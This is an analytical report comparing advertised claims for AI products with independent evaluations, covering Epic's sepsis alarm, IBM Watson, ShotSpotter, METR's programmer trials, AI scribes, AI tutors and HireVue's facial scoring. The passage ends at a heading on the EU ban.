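By the November survey, the managers' margin in favour of technology had shrunk to 12 points, after the largest monthly cut since June 2006. *Fund Managers Cut Their Tech Overweight by the Most Since 2006* (2026) also reports that only 16% wanted companies to increase capital spending, the lowest share since May 2020. In the same survey, 38% said companies were spending too much on AI, according to Al Bayan's *«بنك أوف أمريكا»: أكبر خفض لرهانات الصناديق على أسهم التكنولوجيا* (2026).

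The share of investors who named an AI bubble as the main risk to the world economy rose from 23% in October to 34% in November, according to Kommersant's *Bank of America* (2026). This increase fits the view that investors were correcting their own earlier hype. But people often find reasons to worry after prices have fallen, so the sell-off may partly explain the increase.

The managers' second-largest concern was whether cloud companies could keep up with their growing debts, and 38% thought bonds from the largest of these companies were the most likely source of a credit crisis. A company that builds an excellent AI service can still go bankrupt if it borrows too much to build it.

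Politics may have contributed too. EconoTimes' *Fund Managers Cut Technology Overweight to 12% Amid AI Spending Concerns* (2026) cites a Reuters report that linked the shift to fears that data-centre investment would slow after the US midterm elections. New limits on data centres would reduce chip sales even if every claim about the chips and models were true.

Investors may also have realised the profits would take longer to arrive. If they expect a data centre's profits to start two years later than planned, and discount future profits at 10% a year (dividing by 1.1 for each year of waiting), the data centre is worth about 17% less to them, even if its computers do everything the seller promised. Soto's finding of more investment without higher productivity is consistent with such a delay. Economists call this pattern a J-curve. It occurs because companies often have to reorganise their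 work before a new technology raises productivity.

A fall in share prices doesn't show that claims about AI's abilities were false. GPT-6.2 Astra's perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 came during the sell-off. Investors can be right that a technology works and still pay too much for the companies that make it, as many buyers of internet shares did in 1999.

Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for its latest quarter on 17 November, about double the figure from a year earlier, so demand for its chips had not collapsed. But that revenue is largely money that other companies are spending on AI, and it would be just as high if they were wasting it. Those companies' own profits would be a better test. If delay is the main explanation for the gap between AI claims and results, companies that have used AI for several years should start to become more profitable than similar companies that haven't.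 If the spending rested on hype, the difference in profits should stay small even after they have had time to reorganise.

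## Independent tests of predictive systems in use

*The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) argues that policy debates usually assume AI products work. Auditors of hiring software, for example, mostly check whether it selects enough people from each protected group, and rarely whether it selects good employees, so software that chose applicants at random would probably pass. A product that doesn't work has no benefits to weigh against its harms, so Raji and colleagues want regulators to check first whether it works. The US Food and Drug Administration's guidelines for medical software already take this approach to some extent.

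They took 283 cases from a public database of AI incidents and controversies and sorted the failures into four classes:

- **Impossible tasks.** No software could do the job. Raji and colleagues include reading criminality from faces, and argue that predictive policing also belongs here because nobody has accurate records of when and where crimes occur.
- **Engineering failures.** Idaho built a formula to set benefits for people with disabilities after throwing out two-thirds of its records because of errors. The state called the formula a trade secret until a court ordered it to disclose it.
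- **Failures after deployment.** Police in Las Vegas used unsuitable photographs in almost half of their face recognition searches in one year, which made false matches more likely.
- **Communication failures.** The American Civil Liberties Union ran Amazon's face recognition software on its default setting, and it wrongly matched 28 members of Congress to mugshots. Amazon replied that police should use a stricter setting, but its own marketing had used settings about as loose as the default.

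The first class is the most debatable, as Raji and colleagues partly acknowledge. A program trained on flawed crime records might still predict reported burglaries well enough to be useful.

### Epic's sepsis alarm

Epic Systems sells software that many American hospitals use to keep patient records. In 2018 it released a model that warns of sepsis, a severe reaction to infection that can damage organs. About a third of patients who die in American hospitals have sepsis. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 for the model.

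Researchers at the University of Michigan tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 stays at their own hospital and found an area under the ROC curve of 0.63. At an alert threshold within Epic's recommended range, the model flagged 6,971 stays, or 18%, but only 843 of those patients had sepsis. It missed another 1,709 patients with sepsis, so it caught 33% of the cases. Flagging 18% of stays at random would have caught about 18%.

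Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but used a different definition of sepsis. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic counted every case that a hospital had billed as sepsis, although billing practices differ between hospitals, and dated the start of sepsis to the moment a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. Epic had therefore tested how well the model predicted the sepsis that doctors recognised, at the time they recognised it, although an alarm is most useful for the patients doctors miss.

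The model also used antibiotics as an input. Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis at noon and orders antibiotics, the model's score jumps at 12:15, and the patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis at 2 p.m. A test that counts every score before 2 p.m. credits the model with almost two hours' warning, even though the doctor already suspected sepsis.

A second Michigan team measured this effect in about 77,000 patients. The AUROC was 0.87 when they used scores from the whole hospital stay and 0.62 when they used only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. It was 0.53, barely better than guessing, when they used only scores from before anyone had ordered a blood culture. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) wrongly describes the 0.62 as being "correct 62% of the time", a misreading of the AUROC that some people also made with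 Wang and Kosinski's 0.81.

### Epic's reply

Epic disputed the first Michigan study, as Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The company said that the researchers had picked a low threshold, suited to a team that wants to flag more patients, and had skipped the tuning that hospitals do before using the model. It also said that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom doctors might otherwise have missed.

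The point about the threshold is not a good defense of the model, because the AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold and a higher one would have missed even more cases. The 183 patients are a better argument for the model, since early treatment can save lives, but staff would have had to check about 38 flagged patients to find each of them (6,971 divided by 183).

Some evidence suggested that Epic's sepsis model saved lives. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* mentions a study of 11,500 patients that linked the model to a 4% reduction in deaths among people with sepsis. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, discuss a before-and-after study in which the odds of dying fell by 44% after a hospital introduced the alerts. They warn that staff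 looking harder for sepsis may also diagnose milder cases. If 20 of 100 patients with severe sepsis die, the death rate is 20%. If staff also diagnose 50 patients with mild sepsis, one of whom dies, the rate falls to 14% even if the alerts saved no one.

### The revised model

Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can retrain on their own patients' records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 visits at four American health systems. Andrew Wong was also the first author of the critical Michigan study. The new version's AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, in line with the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had reported, while the old version scored 0.65 to 0.84 at the same hospitals. The new version's AUROC was only slightly lower when the researchers used scores from before clinicians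 showed any sign of suspecting sepsis.

False alarms remained common. With the threshold set to catch 60% of cases, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. The 60% figure excludes patients who developed sepsis in their first hour before a blood count was available, because the model cannot score them reliably. At Michigan, these patients made up 30% of sepsis cases, and counting them as misses would lower the share caught from 60% to 42%.

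Dutta's team tested the new version at Mass General Brigham, a group of hospitals in the northeastern United States, without showing doctors the scores. The AUROC was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on which of three standard definitions of sepsis the researchers used. The choice of patients mattered even more. About two-thirds of the visits were by people who went home from the emergency department, and very few of them had sepsis. It is much easier to rank someone with sepsis above someone with a sprained ankle than above another seriously ill patient. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75.

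Measured performance can also depend on the scoring method. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) evaluated the new version, without local retraining, at three hospitals in the Boston area. The usual method, which takes one score from each hospital stay, gave an AUROC of 0.86. Checking hour by hour whether sepsis followed within eight hours gave an AUROC of 0.62. The first method counted about 6 false alerts for each true one, and the second counted 24.

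Part of the difference comes from how long patients stay. Patients with sepsis typically stayed about a week, and the usual method ignores false alarms long before their sepsis began. The other patients typically stayed less than five hours, which left little time for a false alarm. However, the 0.62 may be unusually low. Wong and colleagues got 0.75 to 0.85 when they judged individual scores over a 12-hour window, at hospitals that had retrained the model.

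The outside tests of the first version exposed weaknesses, and the second version addressed several of them. According to Epic, 95 health care organisations were using the new version by August 2025, while more than 100 were still using the old one.

### Epic's other predictions

*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined 22 outside studies of Epic's tools. Most of the review team works for Northwell Health, a hospital group in New York. The table compares Epic's AUROC with the average from the outside studies.

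| What the tool predicts | Epic's figure | Outside studies |
|---|---|---|
| Deterioration on the ward | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Death in intensive care | 0.90 | 0.89 (one study) |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Sepsis (first version) | 0.76–0.83 | 0.65 |
| Need for end-of-life care | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 |

The first two tools did almost exactly as well as Epic had reported. The end-of-life result is a little unfair to Epic, because two of the three studies covered only cancer patients, who are harder to rank by risk than a mixture of healthy and sick people. In the third study, of people aged 65 and over, the tool scored 0.82, still well below 0.89.

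Epic told TechTarget that the studies mostly tested its first-generation models, and pointed to the good results for its new sepsis model. The reply is fair about sepsis, but it doesn't help the hospitals that still use the first version.

An accurate prediction helps patients only if someone acts on it. RWJBarnabas Health, a hospital group in New Jersey, set up Epic's deterioration tool to call a rapid response team automatically. *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams* (Pennic, 2026) reports that this "reduced mortality by 18%". *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality* (Cheng, 2026) more cautiously calls the result an association. RWJBarnabas ran the study with Rutgers University, so it was assessing its own programme. The result is promising, but a randomised trial would be better evidence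 that the alerts caused the drop in mortality.

### Watson and the cancer doctors

IBM's Watson for Oncology recommended cancer treatments. IBM publicised that its lung cancer recommendations agreed with those of a panel of doctors as much as 96% of the time, while a later Korean study of colon cancer found 48.9% agreement. In *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems*, Lobentanzer (2026) uses the two figures as an example of a product falling short of its advertised performance, but they measure different things.

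Watson marked some treatments as recommended and others as "for consideration". The 48.9% agreement rate includes only cases in which doctors chose a treatment Watson recommended. When the Korean researchers also accepted treatments marked "for consideration", agreement rose to 65.8%. Agreement also varied by type of cancer. IBM's 96% came from a hospital in Bangalore, India, where agreement on colon cancer was 81%. Comparing 81% with 65.8% is fairer and shrinks the gap from 47 points to about 15.

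Lobentanzer attributes some of the disagreement to differences in treatment guidelines, insurance payments and patients. In Korea, agreement fell to about 20% for patients aged 70 and over. A system can be much less useful in one country than in another, so the Indian figure was a poor guide for a Korean hospital.

Neither figure shows whether Watson gave good advice, because when Watson and the doctors disagreed, either could have been right. Only comparing how patients fared could settle it. However, Raji and colleagues report that IBM used invented patients instead of real ones in some of its data, and that Watson then made "unsafe and incorrect" recommendations.

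### Counting gunshots

Police in many American cities have used ShotSpotter, a network of microphones used to detect gunfire. Software locates a loud bang, and if a reviewer at the company decides it was a gunshot, the police get an alert. The company, now called SoundThinking, has advertised an accuracy of 97%.

That figure depends on police departments telling the company about its mistakes. Edgeworth Analytics, a consulting firm the company hired, checked the calculation, but it also relied on the customers' reports. Suppose the system sends 1,000 alerts. Officers find evidence of a shooting at 100 of the locations and report 30 alerts to the company as errors. The company can call the system 97% accurate, while a critic can say only 10% of the alerts led to evidence. The true accuracy could be anywhere in between.

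City auditors have published figures on how often police confirm gunshot alerts. Chicago's inspector general examined about 50,000 alerts from January 2020 to May 2021 and reported in 2021 that police had found evidence of a gun crime in about 9% of cases. New York City's comptroller looked at 940 alerts from June 2023. Police confirmed 13% as shootings, judged 5% to be unfounded, and could not determine whether the other 82% were shootings.

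The company replied that police often find no evidence after real gunfire. A shooter can pick up the cartridge cases or drive away with them, and a revolver doesn't eject any. This is a good reason not to treat the Chicago figure as a measure of accuracy. It is also a problem for the company's own method, because officers who find nothing can't tell whether they should report an error.

Auditors could test the system's accuracy better by firing guns and setting off fireworks at recorded times and places without warning the company's reviewers. A city would still need to know whether the alerts help enough to justify sending officers to so many scenes where they find nothing. The low rate of confirmed shootings matters to that decision even if every alert was for a real gunshot.

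In a San Francisco trial in 2017, one of the company's forensic experts testified that its sales and marketing department, not its engineers, had come up with its earlier guarantee of 80% accuracy.

### Breast screening and driverless taxis

Some AI products have done well in stronger tests than any of these. In Sweden, a team led by Kristina Lång of Lund University randomly assigned about 106,000 women to ordinary breast screening or screening with AI. Two radiologists normally read each scan. In the AI group, software scored each scan for risk and marked suspicious areas, and most low-risk scans went to only one radiologist.

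Screening with AI detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it. The false-alarm rate was almost the same, and radiologists did 44% fewer readings. Detecting more cancers isn't necessarily better, since some would never have caused harm. The team therefore also counted cancers diagnosed between screenings, and in 2026 reported 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. That difference could be due to chance, but the results showed that AI-supported screening was no worse, which is all the trial was designed to show.

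The result applies to radiologists working with one program, and doesn't show that the program could replace them. But the trial avoids the main problems with the sepsis studies, because the team chose the outcome in advance and randomisation made the two groups comparable.

Waymo's driverless taxis have performed well. In a 2024 study, researchers from Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re compared liability claims over 25.3 million driverless miles with claims against human drivers in the same areas. Waymo had two injury claims, compared with about 26 expected for human drivers over the same distance, and 88% fewer property damage claims.

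Waymo helped write the study, so it wasn't fully independent, but the company couldn't easily choose which accidents to include, because other people file the claims. Liability claims leave out crashes for which nobody blamed Waymo. The study supports the claim that Waymo's cars were safer than human drivers where they operated, but not other companies' broader promises of cars that can drive anywhere.

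### Which results reach the public

Raji and colleagues drew their 283 cases from a database of incidents and controversies, so the cases show how AI products fail but not how often. Journalists are also more likely to write about a hospital alarm that misses two-thirds of cases than about one that works as advertised.

Patel and colleagues warn that their averages for Epic's tools may be too high because researchers may be less likely to publish disappointing results. A hospital that finds a model works badly can turn it off without writing a paper. Hospitals could resolve much of this uncertainty by publishing the accuracy checks that many already run on their own data.

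These products are also very different from current general-purpose models. Epic's first sepsis model was a form of logistic regression, which combines measurements such as temperature and blood pressure using fixed weights. Its failure is not evidence about models that can write software or prove theorems. Raji and colleagues called fears of losing control of highly intelligent AI "extremely premature" in 2022, but their cases end in 2021 and can't support that judgment about later models.

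Tests of newer technology could repeat the same mistakes. Dutta and colleagues expect that language models could improve sepsis warnings by reading doctors' notes, including any mention of a suspected infection. A hospital that tests such a system will have to check whether it is predicting sepsis or repeating a suspicion the doctor has already written down.

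## Field trials of promised time savings and learning gains

A promise to save time is harder to check than a sepsis alarm, which a hospital can compare with its own records of who had sepsis. People rarely do the same job from scratch both with and without AI, so users have to guess how long the work would otherwise have taken, and sellers sometimes advertise those guesses. In a field trial, researchers randomly choose who may use a tool, or for which jobs, and then compare the results with and without it.

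### The programmers who thought they were faster

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, ran a trial of this kind for METR with 16 experienced programmers. The programmers listed real tasks, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, from large open-source projects they had worked on for five years on average. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI, and a simulated coin flip then determined whether AI was allowed. When it was, they could use any tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

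The programmers recorded their screens and reported how long each task took, including time spent on changes a reviewer asked for. They completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. Economists and machine-learning experts also predicted the result from a detailed description of the trial and could earn $50 or more for an accurate guess.

| | Change in time when AI was allowed |
|---|---|
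| Forecast by 34 economists | −39% |
| Forecast by 54 machine-learning experts | −38% |
| Programmers' forecast beforehand | −24% |
| Programmers' estimate afterwards | −20% |
| Measured | +19% |

For a task that needs 100 minutes without AI, the programmers expected to take 76 minutes with AI, but they took 119. Afterwards they still believed that AI had cut their time by 20%, which implies that they thought the task would have taken about 149 minutes without it (119 divided by 0.8). They could tell long tasks from short ones fairly well, with a correlation of about 0.6 between forecast and actual times, but they were wrong about the effect of AI.

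The programmers forecast how long each task would take before a coin flip decided whether they could use AI on it, so they couldn't save the easy tasks for AI. The tasks were also fixed in advance, so nobody could look more productive by splitting one task into three. The AI side still got harder tasks by chance. The raw averages showed a 34% slowdown with AI, which fell to 19% once the researchers allowed for how long the programmers had expected each task to take.

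The slowdown is surprising because AI was optional, so programmers who knew when it would slow them down could have worked without it. Recordings show that when programmers could use AI, they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing instructions, waiting for the AI and checking its output. They were also idle a little more often. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Some said working with AI took less effort, which may be why it felt faster.

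With only 16 programmers, the margin of error runs from 2% to 39% slower, so the true slowdown could be close to zero. The programmers also knew their projects unusually well, and AI slowed them more on the tasks they knew best. Becker and colleagues say AI could still save a lot of time on new projects or unfamiliar code, and they expect more reliable AI to speed up even these programmers.

The experts' forecasts were badly wrong, but they weren't necessarily hype. Published experiments had found that AI cut programming time by 21% and 56%, so an economist who predicted a 39% cut was following the available evidence, although it came from artificial tasks.

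### A simpler task and a bigger gain

The 56% comes from a 2023 trial of GitHub Copilot, an assistant that suggests code. Sida Peng and colleagues recruited programmers through the freelance website Upwork and asked them all to write a basic web server in JavaScript. Those with Copilot finished 56% faster, with a margin of error from 21% to 89%, according to Lobentanzer. They underestimated their gain, guessing it was about 35%.

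A basic web server is a standard exercise, and Becker and colleagues note that Copilot had probably been trained on many similar programs. Veterans of a project with a million lines of code know its unwritten rules, which the AI lacks. This difference between the tasks is probably the main reason the results differ. But the trials also used different tools and different kinds of programmer, and less experienced programmers gained most from Copilot.

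Field experiments inside companies found smaller gains than the web server trial. Programmers with Copilot submitted 12.9% to 21.8% more code changes per week at Microsoft, and 7.5% to 8.7% more at Accenture. These estimates are imprecise, partly because many participants didn't follow their assignment. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) cites an average gain of 26% from field experiments, with larger gains for people newer to their jobs. Counting changes can overstate a tool's benefit, since people may submit the same work in smaller pieces and the count leaves out later repairs. In one analysis that Lobentanzer cites, security checks found problems in about a third of the Python code that Copilot had generated.

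### Programmers who would not give up AI

METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025, after many programmers had started using AI agents such as Claude Code. Ten of the original 16 programmers and 47 new ones together supplied more than 800 tasks.

The returning programmers took an estimated 18% less time when they could use AI, with a margin of error from 38% less to 9% more. The new programmers took an estimated 4% less, with a margin from 15% less to 9% more. Neither result rules out a slowdown. The returning programmers' change from a 19% slowdown in the earlier trial to an 18% saving is large, but the two trials' margins of error overlap slightly.

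METR thinks the true savings were larger, because the trial was missing the people and tasks that would have benefited most from AI. More programmers than before declined to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put some people off. Among those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks to avoid being randomly assigned to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 hours by hand. Another completed none of the tasks they were assigned to do without AI.

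Suppose a programmer has eight tasks that take 2 hours each by hand and 1.9 hours with AI, and two tasks that take 20 hours each by hand and 2 hours with AI. AI cuts her total from 56 hours to 19.2, a saving of 66%. If she keeps the two long tasks out of the trial, the researchers will measure a saving of only 5%. But 66% may be too high, because without AI she might never have spent 40 hours on the long tasks.

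The programmers' confidence in AI had therefore made the trial a less reliable test of whether that confidence was justified. METR's argument also depends on the programmers having held back the tasks where AI would have helped most, but its first trial had shown that programmers can badly misjudge how much AI helps them.

Some evidence suggests that the programmers' judgment was better this time. TFD (2026) reanalysed the data in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* and found an overall time saving of 6%. The saving was 12% on tasks where programmers had expected AI to save at least an hour, compared with 5% on the rest. The programmer who gained most saved about 25%. TFD then roughly adjusted for the missing people and tasks, deliberately leaning towards a high figure, and estimated a saving of about 20%. Nobody can know how accurate this estimate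 is, because the missing tasks may be unlike any that the programmers submitted.

### Results from later in 2026

Time savings reported in surveys are much larger than those measured in the trials. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers, including programmers, researchers and company founders, how AI had changed their work. The typical (median) respondent reported working three times as fast, which would mean taking 67% less time.

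When METR asked respondents how much AI increased the value of their work instead of its speed, the typical answers were lower, at between 1.4 and 2 times as much value, depending on the wording. Gains in speed and value can differ because AI changes which tasks people take on. A researcher might use AI to build an interactive display of her data in an afternoon instead of a week, but the display may hardly matter to the project.

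Even the lower figures may be too high. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and keen AI users may have been more likely to respond. Seven respondents said on at least two questions that AI had made their work at least ten times as valuable. METR could inspect public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group. They may have learned from the first trial to distrust their impressions, or they may have overcorrected and estimated too low.

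For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks studying the AI company's internal test results, computing budgets and staff surveys. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) summarises METR's main finding that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the previous pace, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks. METR tentatively attributes 80% of the acceleration to help from AI. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The assessment was not a randomised trial, but it measured the company's output instead of asking staff how much faster they felt.

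The newest experiment, METR's pilot *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (published 30 November 2026), gave participants eight hours to make the same program for training a model run faster. METR randomly assigned them one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The fixed task stops people from holding back the work they most want AI to do, and nobody has to give up AI altogether. But because everyone had AI, the pilot can't show how much faster either group was than people working without it.

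The 19% slowdown therefore applies to experts using the tools of early 2025. By late 2026, the evidence pointed to a real speed-up in programming and AI research, although estimates of its size varied widely.

### Five minutes per patient

Doctors hear a similar promise about AI scribes, which record their conversations with patients and draft the medical notes. Microsoft's *DAX Copilot* advertises "5 minutes saved per clinician per encounter on average". The figure comes from the company's survey of 879 clinicians who used the product. In March 2025, when it launched a new assistant that included DAX, Microsoft (2025) listed the five minutes that clinicians had reported among outcomes its customers had "already realized".

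Paul Lukac of UCLA Health and colleagues tested DAX and a competing scribe, Nabla, in a randomised trial of 238 doctors in 14 specialties. They assigned the doctors to DAX, Nabla or their usual way of writing notes for two months, and used computer logs to measure time spent on notes (*Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, 2025).

Doctors with Nabla cut their average time per note by 41 seconds, from 4 minutes 30 seconds to 3 minutes 49 seconds, according to UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time*. Doctors without a scribe also got 18 seconds faster, so the difference between the groups was 23 seconds. Comparing only Nabla users before and after would have attributed all 41 seconds to the software. Lukac's team estimated that Nabla reduced time per note by 9.5%. The estimate for DAX was 1.7%, which could easily be due to chance. The margins of error for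 the two products overlap, so the trial doesn't show that Nabla is better than DAX.

These doctors spent less than five minutes on each note before they had a scribe, so a scribe could not have saved them five minutes of note-writing per patient. Microsoft's customers may have had longer notes or counted time saved on other work.

Doctors' impressions of scribes can also be right on average but unreliable individually. *Subjective and Objective Impacts of Ambulatory AI Scribes* (2026) followed 310 doctors at the University of California, San Francisco, who chose to use a scribe. Their average time on notes fell from 22.2 minutes per scheduled hour to 17.3, and 86.5% of the 252 who answered a survey said their time on notes had fallen. The study had no comparison group, so some of the drop may have happened anyway, as it did at UCLA.

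The same study found no clear link between the time doctors thought they had saved and the time they had actually saved. A doctor whose time hadn't changed had a 31% chance of saying that the scribe had "significantly" reduced it, compared with 43% for a doctor who had saved 20 minutes per scheduled hour. A hospital manager therefore couldn't find out which doctors benefited just by asking them.

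Larger studies also find modest savings. Lisa Rotenstein and colleagues studied 8,581 clinicians at five American academic centres, 21% of whom had adopted an AI scribe. HealthDay's *AI scribe use modestly reduces clinical documentation time* (2026) reports that adoption was associated with 16 fewer minutes of documentation, and The Medical Republic's *Not much time saved by AI scribes, large study finds* specifies that this was over an eight-hour day. TechTarget's *AI scribes deliver modest time savings, but still boost clinician experience* contrasts the 16 minutes with claims of about an hour a day. A saving of five minutes per patient would come to 100 minutes a day for a doctor who sees 20 patients. A randomised trial summarised in Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial* found a saving of 0.36 hours, or about 22 minutes, a day.

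AI scribes look far better in simulations than in real practices. *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation* found that a scribe cut documentation time by 69% in simulated primary care visits. *Ambient scribe in general practice* had observers time real consultations and found a saving of 43 seconds on documentation. The consultations were no shorter overall, so the saving didn't let doctors see more patients.

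In the UCLA trial, burnout scores improved by about 7% with either product compared with the control group, and the trial reported by Consultant360 also found less exhaustion. Both results are based on self-reports from doctors who knew whether they had a scribe, and even a sham AI can make people rate their own performance more highly. But if a scribe makes the working day less tiring, a hospital might reasonably pay for it even if it saves little time.

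### AI tutors in three settings

In randomised trials of AI tutors reported in 2026, results ranged from a large gain to a loss. In Sierra Leone, teachers led pupils in using Google's Gemini tutor for eight weeks. Google DeepMind's *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone* (2026) reports that maths scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations, enough to move an average pupil to about the 60th percentile.

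The gain from Google's AI tutor in Sierra Leone was equivalent to more than a year of typical progress for pupils there, but it would represent less time in a school where pupils learn faster. Stronger students gained most, so the tutor may have widened the gap between them and their classmates. Google was reporting on its own product, which is a reason to want an independent trial.

*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) tested the exercise website Khan Academy with an AI tutor in 18 Tennessee middle schools. Scores rose slightly, by about as much as they had with Khan Academy alone. Students seldom used the tutor, so the trial shows what a school might get if it switches the tutor on and leaves students to find it, but not how well the tutor teaches students who use it.

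In *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring*, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared sections of the same courses, taught by 30 instructors at an American university. Access to the AI tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations, enough to move an average student down to about the 36th percentile.

Some students may have relied on the tutor instead of thinking for themselves. Lobentanzer cites a randomised trial in which students who studied with ChatGPT scored 57.5% on a surprise test 45 days later, while those who studied without it scored 68.5%. This finding is consistent with the university result, but it doesn't prove that the same thing happened there.

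The three tutoring trials differ in the students' ages, the product and the measure of success, so they can't show which difference mattered. Teachers organised the sessions in Sierra Leone, and their role may have been as important as the software. A university that bought an AI tutor because of the Sierra Leone result would be relying on evidence about younger pupils guided by teachers.

### Does AI usually fall short of expectations?

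Lobentanzer's review of controlled trials and outside tests argues that AI agents generally do less than people expect before using them. Lobentanzer says this "expectation-realisation gap" arises because people use the tools only part of the time, checking the output takes time, and trials measure different things from what was promised.

Doctors at UCLA used Nabla in 29.5% of visits. If its 23-second advantage came entirely from those visits, it saved about 78 seconds on each. Partial use therefore explains some of the gap between 23 seconds and five minutes, but most of the gap remains.

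The evidence on checking is less certain. According to the review, METR's programmers slowed down because reviewing and fixing AI code took longer than the AI had saved them. But Becker and colleagues listed unreliable AI as one of five likely causes and warned against drawing strong conclusions about any of them. The programmers spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output, or roughly 11 minutes of a 119-minute task, too little to account for the 19 extra minutes.

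Mismatched measures make the size of the gap uncertain. If Microsoft's five-minute figure included work other than writing notes, comparing it with UCLA's time per note doesn't measure how far the product fell short. The review's comparison of Watson's agreement rates has the same problem.

The review's choice of studies doesn't support a general claim. Lobentanzer aims to use the strongest evidence from three fields but gives no rule for choosing it. Lobentanzer concludes that the gap is "directionally consistent", although in the first Copilot trial the review describes, users gained more than they thought. The review covers METR's first trial but not the second, which came out the same month as the review. It also counts Epic's sepsis model and Watson as evidence about AI agents, although neither carries out multi-step tasks. Its description of the San Francisco doctors omits the fall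 in their average time on notes.

Researchers could test this more fairly by choosing a set of advertised savings before seeing any results, then finding or running a trial of each product. Until then, the review is good evidence that large gaps occur, but not of how common they are.

The review argues more convincingly that average gains are a poor guide for a particular buyer. In a study of 5,172 customer-support workers, an AI assistant raised productivity by 15% on average. Less skilled workers gained most, while the most experienced gained less and sometimes gave worse service. In San Francisco, the doctors who had been slowest at writing notes saved the most time. A company with mostly experienced staff should therefore expect a smaller gain than the average, even when the average is accurate.

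## Case files on products that were penalised, withdrawn or banned

Field trials can show that a product falls short of its advertising, but rarely what the company knew. Legal files sometimes show this, because investigators can demand internal documents. The files also preserve the exact wording of advertisements that the company may since have deleted, and the answers it told sales staff to give doubtful customers.

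Most of these files record only one side, however. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, can issue a complaint once it has "reason to believe" that a company has broken the law. Companies usually settle without admitting anything, so no court tests the allegations. Regulators also choose their cases, and a product can leave the market without any regulator acting.

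### HireVue and the applicants' faces

HireVue, a Utah company, sells software for job interviews in which applicants record answers to set questions. For several years the software also scored applicants' facial movements, and HireVue promoted its scores as a faster and fairer way to hire. By late 2019 more than 100 employers were using the automated scoring. The Washington Post reported that facial movements could make up 29% of a score.

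In November 2019 the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, asked the FTC to investigate HireVue. The group called HireVue's scoring unfair, partly because applicants couldn't find out how it worked, and accused the company of deception for denying that it used facial recognition. The denial was accurate if "facial recognition" means identifying a person, but an applicant could easily have taken it to mean that the software didn't analyse faces.

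The FTC never announced a case against HireVue, but in January 2021 the company said it had stopped using facial analysis in new assessments. It said the visual data contributed only about 0.25% of the predictive power for most jobs, and its chief executive said this contribution wasn't worth the concern it caused.

A measure can count for a lot in a score and still add almost nothing to the prediction. If applicants who give good answers also tend to smile more, scoring smiles adds little information beyond the answers, but it still takes points from applicants who answer well without smiling.

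HireVue announced the change alongside an outside audit, but the audit examined fairness in one type of assessment, not whether facial movements predict job performance. The company gave up a feature it had promoted, under public pressure and at little loss to itself, but there was no official finding that the feature didn't work.

### Scowling without anger

HireVue was scoring job applicants, but many other products claim to detect emotions. In *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (2019), the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and four colleagues reviewed more than 1,000 papers on the science behind such claims. They asked whether people reliably make a certain face when they feel a certain emotion, whether they make it only then, and whether the pattern holds across cultures and situations.

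Angry adults scowled about 30% of the time, which is more often than chance would predict, but people also scowl when they are concentrating or have a stomach ache. Suppose 10 of 100 employees in a meeting are angry, and that 30% of the angry ones and 10% of the others scowl. Software that detects scowls perfectly will flag three angry people and nine who aren't.

Later research suggests that expressions do carry some information. In 2021 Alan Cowen and colleagues used software to analyse six million online videos and found that 16 kinds of facial expression tended to occur in similar situations, such as weddings or sports, around the world. The study didn't measure what the people in the videos felt. Cowen also founded Hume AI, which sells software that interprets emotion in voices.

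### What the European Union banned

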